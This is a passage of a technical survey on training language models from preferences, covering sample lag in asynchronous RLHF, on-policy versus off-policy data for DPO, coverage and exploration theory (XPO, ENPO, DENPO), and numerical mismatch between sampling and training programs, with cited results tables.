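Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, first measured how much lag each loss could tolerate. They generated $N$ mini-batches at a time, then made $N$ updates on them, with $N$ between 1 and 64. A run had 256 updates, so at $N=64$ the policy generated data only four times. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and a fixed reward model labelled the summaries.

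PPO was the best method at $N=1$ and about as good at $N=2$, but it got much worse as $N$ grew. RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, also got worse. Online DPO was the most robust to lag and the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Its use of two samples per prompt, where the others use one, doesn't explain this robustness, because fine-tuning on the better of two samples also did poorly with lag.

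A likely reason is that DPO, like the regression methods, learns from differences between responses, and under a fixed reward these differences don't depend on which policy generated the responses. A policy gradient, however, is an average over the current policy's responses, so old samples give a biased estimate unless the method corrects for their age.

Larger policies were more robust to lag. With a 410-million-parameter policy, online DPO did much worse in some high-lag runs. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even $N=64$ came close to the best result. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't make training more robust to lag.

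In full asynchronous runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the lag to a single update and lost nothing measurable:

| Task and model | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate in 230 minutes | 57.2% in 142 minutes |
| School maths, Rho-1B | 52.2% correct in 218 minutes | 52.6% in 129 minutes |

Another option was to use idle hardware to sample four responses per prompt and train on the best and the worst. This made summarisation training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version, but the policy moved further from the starting model to reach the same win rate.

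The later *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) replaces the usual objective with one suited to off-policy data. It reports speedups of four times or more on tasks that include preference tuning, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Most other recent work is on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which involve no preference game but raise the same problem of old samples.

Policy-gradient methods usually correct for old samples by weighting each one by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. Over a long response, small changes in token probabilities multiply. If each of 100 tokens has become 5% more likely, the whole response gets a weight of about 131. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a few responses with large weights can dominate an update. They lower the learning rate when this happens and report stable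 training with samples up to 128 steps old.

*GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO deteriorates at a lag of 16 updates and collapses at 32. Its modified method, which controls how gradients align, scored 53.7% on reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-8B at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for synchronised GRPO. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matches or beats GRPO.

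A lag limit may only be meaningful for a given learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the synchronisation interval, so doubling the interval meant roughly halving the learning rate. This is because the amount the policy has changed since it generated the samples matters more than the number of updates.

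Runs beyond this limit often improved for a while before collapsing, and lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. A short run can therefore make an unsafe lag look safe.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to overlap generation with training while keeping every sample strictly on-policy. Common practice is less strict, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that recent results with language models "tend to be slightly outside of the theoretical proofs".

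### Lag in a preference game

Noukhovitch, Lanchantin, Song and their colleagues all used fixed rewards, under which lag would not harm an exact update. But a win rate measured against an old policy can push the current policy in the wrong direction.

The earlier three-response cycle, in which each response beats the next 80% of the time, gives a sense of the danger. Take INPO's exact update with a uniform reference policy, $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$. Near the equilibrium, the remaining distance changes by these factors per update:

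| Opponent used for the win rates | Factor per update |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.87 |
| Policy from one update ago | 0.98 |
| Policy from two updates ago | 1.02 |

A lag of one update nearly stops progress, and a lag of two makes the policy spiral away from the equilibrium. With steps a tenth as large ($\eta=5$), the method still converges at lags of up to about 21 updates. The tolerable lag is again roughly inversely proportional to the step size, although here the changing opponent is what limits it.

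When cycles are weaker, the equilibrium stays stable at larger lags, and if $\beta$ is above about 0.17 in this example, no amount of lag makes it unstable. Since measured preference cycles are weak, the effect of lag may be small in practice. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because they used a preference model and saw no harm from light shuffling. But the shuffling mixed slightly older pairs with slightly newer ones, so it wasn't a clean test of lag.

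### When a model's own samples are worse

Fresh samples are not always the best data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained five models with DPO for two rounds. In each round they used either the model's own samples ("on") or responses from UltraFeedback, which other models had written ("off"). PairRM labelled both kinds of data, so the preferences were consistent. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

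| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, off | Off, on | On, off | On, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

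In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained 0.44 times as much. Zephyr did best with UltraFeedback in the first round and its own samples in the second. The three weakest models did better with UltraFeedback in both rounds, but the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are mostly around a point or less and could be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what good responses look like and needs diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality data.

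To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, whose responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. Training the starting model on Llama's responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama's responses added 8.6 points, compared with only 3.0 for more training on UltraFeedback.

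Zephyr's own samples added 12.5 points at that stage, more than Llama's did, even though Llama was then the slightly stronger model. This suggests that on-policy samples help for reasons other than their quality. But the raw win rates were almost identical (36.9% with Zephyr's own samples and 37.0% with Llama's), so the advantage appears only after correcting for length.

Sun and colleagues also propose choosing the data by having the annotator compare the model's responses with those in the dataset and training on whichever set wins more often. At the start, Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The rule usually picked the better data, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points and training on Zephyr's own responses added only 5.5.

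Switching data can also be risky with other losses. With SLiC-HF, another offline preference method, Llama's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after the training data changed from UltraFeedback to the model's own samples.

A weak model's own samples seem to make poor training data mainly because few of them are good. This fits the common practice of starting from a well-trained model and may explain why DNO-Prct's teacher responses helped.

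### Why do fresh samples help at all?

One obvious explanation is coverage, meaning that fresh samples include the responses the algorithm needs to learn about. Two other explanations don't depend on coverage. Both start from a puzzle in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. The online preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so sampling more responses can't add information about what the annotators prefer.

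*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper by Swamy and colleagues, proves that two-stage training and direct offline training give the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards. (The version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the ideal solutions.) In practice, the two methods give different policies.

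The experiments used Pythia models on Reddit summaries and kept the DPO loss, the preference data and the starting model the same. The "online" version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a learned reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
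| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, continuing from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

All the samples in each online run came from the model as it was before that run's first update. Much of the advantage over a fixed human dataset is therefore available without drawing new samples as the model changes.

Swamy and colleagues argue that the advantage arises because checking a response is often easier than writing one. A simple reward model can learn from limited data to recognise a good summary. Training then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one.

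In support, they showed that a reward model smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size. They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear on tasks where checking is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary the model can't see, the score went from 0.354 to 0.352 with online training.

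Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit too. Two-word summaries are so short that offline data can cover most of the sensible options. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the references, and no method benefits much from a poor reward model.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, instead examine what happens when a model can't represent the ideal reward or policy. Assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they prove:

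| What the models can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| The true reward but not the ideal policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online sampling may not close the gap |
| The ideal policy but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither, with the same limitations | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
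| Neither, where one class is strictly more expressive | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

If a model can't fit every response, the training data determine which responses it fits poorly. Online sampling can move the errors away from responses the current policy is likely to give. In this analysis, the online version also gets new judgments from the true annotator, whereas Swamy and colleagues used only a reward model learned from the original data.

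Experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) broadly agree with the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half the policy's layers and used a perfect reward, but online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy.

They also support the idea that rewards are easier to learn. Like a network that fits the exact update, a DPO policy must predict the final score at every token, and this mixes the reward with the reference model's behavior. In a two-token example where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, they prove that with $n$ comparisons the error of reward learning is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least about $d/n$. These bounds separate the methods only when data are scarce, which for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$ means fewer than about 14,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

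Varying the amount of data could therefore help tell the explanations apart. If the advantage comes from rewards being easier to learn, it should shrink as the number of human comparisons grows. If it comes from a policy that can't represent the ideal solution, more data won't remove it, but a larger policy should. The gap that Tang and colleagues measured closed only slowly as the policy grew about 14-fold, which is some evidence against limited capacity being the whole explanation.

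Another test is whether PPO helps on the ROUGE-L task, where online DPO did not. Shi and colleagues read that result as a sign that the policy was too limited for online DPO to help. If so, PPO could still do better, because it maximises the learned reward directly. Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts no gain from PPO either.

The answer affects how often a developer needs new samples. If the benefit comes mostly from a good reward model, one large batch of scored responses may capture much of it. If a limited reward model's errors change as the policy changes, the developer has to keep sampling from the current policy. When the annotator is a stronger model such as GPT-4, as in DNO-Prct, each new judgment also adds information that the original dataset lacked.

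## Can a model learn about good responses that it rarely produces?

Fresh samples contain only what the current policy already tends to produce. If the policy produces an excellent response once in a billion attempts, the annotator will almost certainly never see it, even in fresh samples. Coverage theory studies how much this limits learning.

### What coverage measures

The simplest measure is the probability ratio from REBEL's guarantee. A sampling policy $\mu$ covers a target policy $\pi$ with coefficient $C$ if

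$$\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\le C$$

If the target gives some response half the time and the sampling policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is at least 500. (DNO's error bound uses a related coefficient.)

When coverage is poor, training may miss a good response or raise the probability of a bad one that nobody has judged. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) analyse the second problem in *The Importance of Online Data*, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. They prove that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference policy covers every possible policy. Standard RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning that the reference policy covers the policies within a certain KL distance of it.

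A simplified version of their counterexample has three responses. The reference policy produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$, and annotators are indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_2$. On this data, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) therefore fit equally well, although the second has infinite KL divergence from the reference. RLHF estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples, so it penalises $y_3$ as soon as the policy starts to produce it.

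For language models the separation is less clear, because they never give a response zero probability. Suppose the least likely 100-token response has a reference probability of $10^{-510}$, which makes the global coefficient $10^{510}$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the theorem for RLHF requires coverage of every policy within a KL distance of 20 from the reference policy. One such policy produces that response 1.7% of the time, so the local coefficient is at least $10^{508}$, and neither bound guarantees anything. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL distance still allows enormous probability ratios, and assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small.

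HyPO adds a KL penalty to offline DPO and estimates the penalty from fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL distance from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO, so controlling drift explains only part of the advantage of online training.

Probability ratios also don't account for generalisation. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, comparisons that vary one quality at a time can teach a model that an accurate, brief answer is best, even when the data contain no such answer. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can extrapolate this way when the sampled responses vary enough in every relevant feature.

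### How each round can improve the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use this feature-based kind of coverage to explain why on-policy training works well. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(y)\big)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and training changes only the weights $\theta$. In each round, the current policy writes $n$ pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and the algorithm minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. The target is the usual RLHF solution with a fixed reference policy.

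Their coverage coefficient measures how much more the target's responses vary than the sampled ones, in the feature direction where the difference is greatest. If the weights are at distance $r$ from the target's, the coefficient is at most $e^{2r}$. The error after a round satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx A\,C(r_k)$$

where $C(r_k)$ is the coefficient at the current distance and $A$ is inversely proportional to the batch size. A smaller error gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Taking the worst case $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 5 and $A=0.000284$ gives:

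| Round | Distance from target | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.03 |

If the batch were a quarter of the size, the first round would be guaranteed only to end at distance 5, where it started. The batch therefore has to exceed a threshold set by the initial coverage. Above that threshold, the error shrinks at least geometrically until it reaches the noise level of a single batch.

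An offline learner keeps its initial coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that any method restricted to samples from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the initial distance. With $C=22{,}026$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these bounds give about 220 million comparisons offline and 250,000 on-policy, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

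The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the target belongs to the policy class, and that the target's responses vary in every feature direction. A real network's features change during training. The constants are also large, so with 1,000 features the required batch is in the billions of comparisons even if coverage is perfect.

In the experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts over five rounds. On-policy DPO clearly beat off-policy DPO, which made five passes over the first round's data and soon stopped improving. However, on-policy DPO trained on five times as many labelled pairs, because it received new labels in every round. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

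Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. The steady on-policy improvement fits the theory, but it can't confirm that the error shrinks geometrically, because a win rate doesn't measure distance from the target policy.

### When the sampled pairs teach nothing

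INPO also samples from its current policy, but *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that this can fail badly. In its counterexample, response $a$ always beats $b$, $b$ always beats $c$, and $a$ ties with $c$. The reference policy almost always answers $b$ and gives $a$ and $c$ a probability of $\epsilon=e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each.

At $\beta=0.01$, the regularised equilibrium answers $a$ about 78% of the time, $c$ 21% and $b$ 1%. INPO has to discover this from its own samples. As long as both responses in every pair are $b$, its loss is the same for all policies, so nothing moves it away from the reference. A pair includes $a$ or $c$ with a probability of at most $4\epsilon$, so finding one takes about $e^{1/(4\beta)}/4$ pairs on average:

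| $\beta$ | $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ | Pairs needed to find $a$ or $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 148 | 37 |
| 0.01 | $7\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| 0.0025 | $3\times10^{43}$ | $7\times10^{42}$ |

The formal proof holds only for $\beta$ below about 0.09, so it does not cover the first row, where $\beta$ is slightly larger, but the concern is minor at that strength.

The exponent comes from how rare a response can be and still be worth finding. A policy that always answers $a$ incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\ln(1/\epsilon)=1/4$. It beats the reference almost every time, so its win rate minus the penalty is about 75%. With a smaller $\beta$, a rarer response can achieve the same value.

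The counterexample therefore uses a different reference policy for each $\beta$. For a given model, lowering $\beta$ doesn't make any response harder to sample. If the model gives a strong answer 1% of the time, finding one takes about 100 samples regardless of $\beta$. The bound matters when $\beta$ is small, the best responses are extremely rare under the reference policy, and the more common responses provide no information about them.

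This difficulty can arise even without preference cycles. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) had already proved a similar result in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for online DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences and only two responses. For some reference policies, online DPO can need more than $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds with one pair each, or about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$.

### Why the two results are compatible

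The negative results concern how large a batch must be to contain useful comparisons, and Kim and colleagues describe what happens once it is that large. Suppose there are two responses and the starting policy gives the better one with probability $\epsilon$. The variance of its samples is about $\epsilon$, while the target's can be up to $1/4$. The coverage coefficient can therefore be up to $1/(4\epsilon)$, which equals the number of pairs in the table above when $\epsilon=e^{-1/(4\beta)}$.

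The positive theorem therefore has the same exponential in its batch-size threshold. Kim and colleagues state that on-policy and offline methods both need about $C$ samples before they can learn. On-policy training needs this many in each of a few rounds, while offline training needs this many again for every improvement in accuracy.

They also propose avoiding the threshold by drawing half the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that varies as widely as possible in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the required batch size no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But constructing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to each prompt.

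### XPO's added likelihood term

XPO, the method in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, encourages exploration by adding one term to online DPO. Each round compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y_i$ from the reference policy, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is summed over all pairs so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the incentive. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference already gives, which leaves more probability for other responses. In the earlier example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, many policies fitted the data equally well. If $y_3$ had a tiny reference probability instead of zero, XPO would favour the policies that gave $y_3$ a higher probability. This would be dangerous offline, but in online training the policy soon produces $y_3$,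 the annotator judges it, and the next update corrects any mistake.

Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. Xie and colleagues prove that, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the problem meets a condition on how hard it is to explore, XPO avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ regardless of the starting policy's coverage. In a small experiment, XPO used much less preference data than other versions of DPO to match their performance. With a real network, though, the probability that XPO frees may go to nonsensical responses.

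Some exploration bonuses fail to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine methods that favour reward models under which the best policy would score highly. They prove that with a KL penalty such a bonus doesn't change the resulting policy. Raising every reward equally is enough to raise the bonus, and this leaves preferences unchanged because they depend only on reward differences.

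XPO avoids this problem. Its extra term is equivalent to a bonus for the best policy's value minus the average reward of the reference policy's responses, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. Li and colleagues instead fix the bonus by making it depend explicitly on the reference policy.

Other methods estimate what the data are missing. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses past comparisons to compute a bonus that is larger in directions of the model's representation space that those comparisons cover poorly. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) trains a separate policy to collect responses whose reward is most uncertain. All these methods assume that a reward exists.

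### Exploring a preference game

In a game without a reward, a policy that finds good responses may still lose to an opponent it hasn't seen. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* therefore proposes Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which trains a second policy, the explorer, to find poorly covered parts of the game.

The main policy $\pi_t$ fits INPO's exact update by regression on estimated win rates. An extra term raises the likelihood of the policy's own recent samples. This term is the opposite of XPO's because it keeps the policy close to its previous version and makes training more stable.

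The explorer $\tilde\pi$ supplies the novelty. Together with an alternative policy $\pi'$, it maximises

$$\frac{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}}[g(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}[g(y)]\Big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal{D}_s}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))^2\big]},\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi'(y)}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the set of pairs from round $s$ and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The ratio is large if $\pi_t$ and $\pi'$ agree on the pairs collected so far but disagree about the explorer's responses. In the counterexample, pairs of $b$ with itself add nothing to the denominator, so an explorer that often answers $a$ or $c$ scores highly. The annotator then sees the missing responses almost immediately.

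The paper proves that ENPO's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, with no exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. The guarantee covers the average policy or the best one in the run, but not the last one. The guarantee also requires more annotation each round, because the win rates of all stored responses must be re-estimated against a growing number of opponents. The first 100 rounds take about 26 million verdicts.

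ENPO's polynomial bound is also large. At $\beta=0.01$, it guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after more than $10^{18}$ rounds, while INPO's lower bound is about $10^{10}$ pairs. The theory therefore shows that ENPO scales better as $\beta$ approaches zero, but not that it needs less data at $\beta=0.01$.

### What DENPO replaces

Direct ENPO (DENPO) is the version for language models:

| Component | ENPO | DENPO as tested |
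|---|---|---|
| Win rates | All stored responses, against a growing number of opponents | New pairs only, against four opponents |
| Policy update | Exact minimum of the loss | One pass of gradient training |
| Explorer | Maximises the ratio above | Learns to exaggerate the latest policy update |

The new explorer is a major departure. A series of simplifications turns its objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})$$

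The exact solution is proportional to $\pi_{t-1}(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})^{1/b}$. With $b=1$, this is the new policy, and a smaller $b$ moves the policy further in the direction of the latest update. DENPO approximates this solution with a DPO loss, treating whichever response in a pair gained more probability as the winner.

This objective doesn't measure coverage. If all samples in the counterexample are $b$, the explorer has only identical responses to compare and learns nothing from them. The likelihood term would even make $b$ more common. DENPO can therefore get stuck just as INPO does, and ENPO's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

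DENPO still did well in practice. The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. The first score in each cell is the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the second is the Arena-Hard win rate. A smaller inverse step size means larger steps:

| Inverse step size | $\beta$ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
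| 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 45.8%, 50.8% | 44.3%, 50.7% |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 44.2%, 48.6% | 45.5%, 53.1% |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 39.6%, 38.7% | 47.5%, 51.4% |
| 0.00094 | 0.000625 | 26.8%, 17.7% | 47.9%, 55.1% |

The untrained model scored 28.6% and 36.4%, and XPO scored 40.8% and 45.3%. DENPO's clearest advantage is that it stays stable at large step sizes, where INPO ended up worse than the starting model. INPO was slightly ahead at the smallest step size tested, which was also its best setting, so even smaller steps might have improved it further.

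DENPO used about 16 GPU-hours per round, compared with 7 for INPO. In a single run with nearly equal GPU time, DENPO scored 46.5% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, while INPO's best checkpoint within six rounds scored 45.2%. But DENPO needed fewer annotations, averaging 46.9% after two rounds and 320,000 comparisons, compared with INPO's 45.8% after three rounds and 600,000 comparisons.

These comparisons change both the likelihood term and the explorer, so they can't show whether exploration caused the gain. The pattern suggests that the likelihood term, which is meant to stabilise large updates, is the more likely cause. The preferences also contained no cycles, because the annotator was a reward model that scores each response separately.

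The INPO runs also suggest that ordinary chat prompts are very different from the counterexample. At $\beta=0.0025$, the worst-case factor is about $3\times10^{43}$, yet INPO gained 17 points on AlpacaEval from 480,000 sampled responses. An instruction-tuned model probably gives a fairly good answer to most ordinary chat prompts within eight attempts. Exploration should matter more for problems the model almost never solves, such as the difficult proofs Xie and colleagues use as their motivating example.

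## What goes wrong in the gradient when the training system grows?

A large training system has two probability distributions for the current policy, rather than the single one assumed so far. One program, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses as fast as possible, and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

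Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote this difference into the REINFORCE update. If $\mu$ is the policy as the sampling program computes it and $\pi$ is the policy as the training program computes it, the update actually follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward. The theory requires $\mu$ and $\pi$ to be the same. Training that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy, even without any deliberate lag between sampling and training. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Yao and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

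Most differences are far smaller, but they can add up over a response. If the training program's log-probability is higher by 0.001 at every token, the difference after 2,000 tokens is 2, and the two programs' probabilities for the response differ by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$. Independent random errors of about 0.001 would mostly cancel, adding up to only about 0.045, a factor of less than 1.05.

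### Sums in a different order

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A GPU program (a "kernel") often changes this order based on how many requests it processes together. The probabilities for one prompt therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sampled 1,000 answers to a single prompt from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. After that, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also change a model's answers.

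Kernels that always add in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical, but took 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model. With such kernels, Thinking Machines could also make the two programs agree to the last bit, and training on maths problems then ran smoothly. Training also ran smoothly with the ordinary programs if importance weights corrected for the mismatch. Without either remedy, the reward collapsed partway through training.

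The best evidence that mismatch alone can make a run collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). It introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical REINFORCE runs. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run's score on competition maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while the VeXact run reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same instability, so the problem requires separate programs for sampling and training, but not a very large model.

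### Three more bits of precision

Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range but stores few digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has three more bits for the digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.00098. But FP16 covers a much narrower range. Its largest value is only about 66,000, and developers have to rescale the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero.

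Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that precision is the root of the problem. In their measurements, switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it initially solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100%:

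| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Later collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the training library | Yes |
| GRPO with truncated weights for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Yes |
| GRPO that drops responses with large weights | BF16 | 95% | No |
| Policy gradient with plain importance weights | FP16 | 99% | No |

With FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically. FP16 also helped with a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and LoRA training, where the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps. Using 32-bit numbers for sampling alone also stabilised BF16 training but made sampling nearly three times slower.

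The change takes very little effort, so it is probably the most useful single remedy for models of this size. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's limited range could cause trouble in extremely large models. Many developers are also moving towards 8-bit sampling to save time, which makes the mismatch worse.

### Weighting the samples

Importance weights are the ratios that policy-gradient methods use to correct for old samples. Here each response $y$ has weight $w=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, and these weights again add noise.

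Thinking Machines measured a KL divergence of about 0.001 between the two programs in the run with importance weights. If this is an average per token and the errors are small, random and independent, the logarithm of a 2,000-token response's weight $w$ has a standard deviation of 2. A few responses then have large weights and most have small ones, so 1,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. If FP16 made that standard deviation 24 times smaller, they would carry about as much information as 993 unweighted ones. This may be why plain importance weights worked so well in FP16.

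Practical methods reduce noise but add some bias. Truncation caps large weights, and masking discards the responses or tokens that have them. With a limit of 3, a weight of 7.4 becomes 3 under truncation and 0 under masking. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later paper on the same work by Yao and colleagues, reports that truncated weights let developers sample in 8-bit precision without losing performance relative to BF16.

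Another way to reduce noise is to weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify this as an approximation. If the ratio at token $t$ is $1+\delta_t$, then

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

and differentiating the right-hand side gives a gradient with token-level weights. The approximation is good only if the sum of the differences is small. In the 2,000-token example, the exact weight is 7.4 for the whole response, while each token-level weight is only 1.001.

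Even so, the token-level correction mattered a great deal in their experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model with 8-bit sampling and BF16 training. With one update per batch, the weighted policy gradient was the most stable method they tried, and removing the weights caused a rapid collapse. Qi and colleagues found that token-level weights failed, but they made four updates per batch and applied the weights to GRPO, so the results don't directly conflict.

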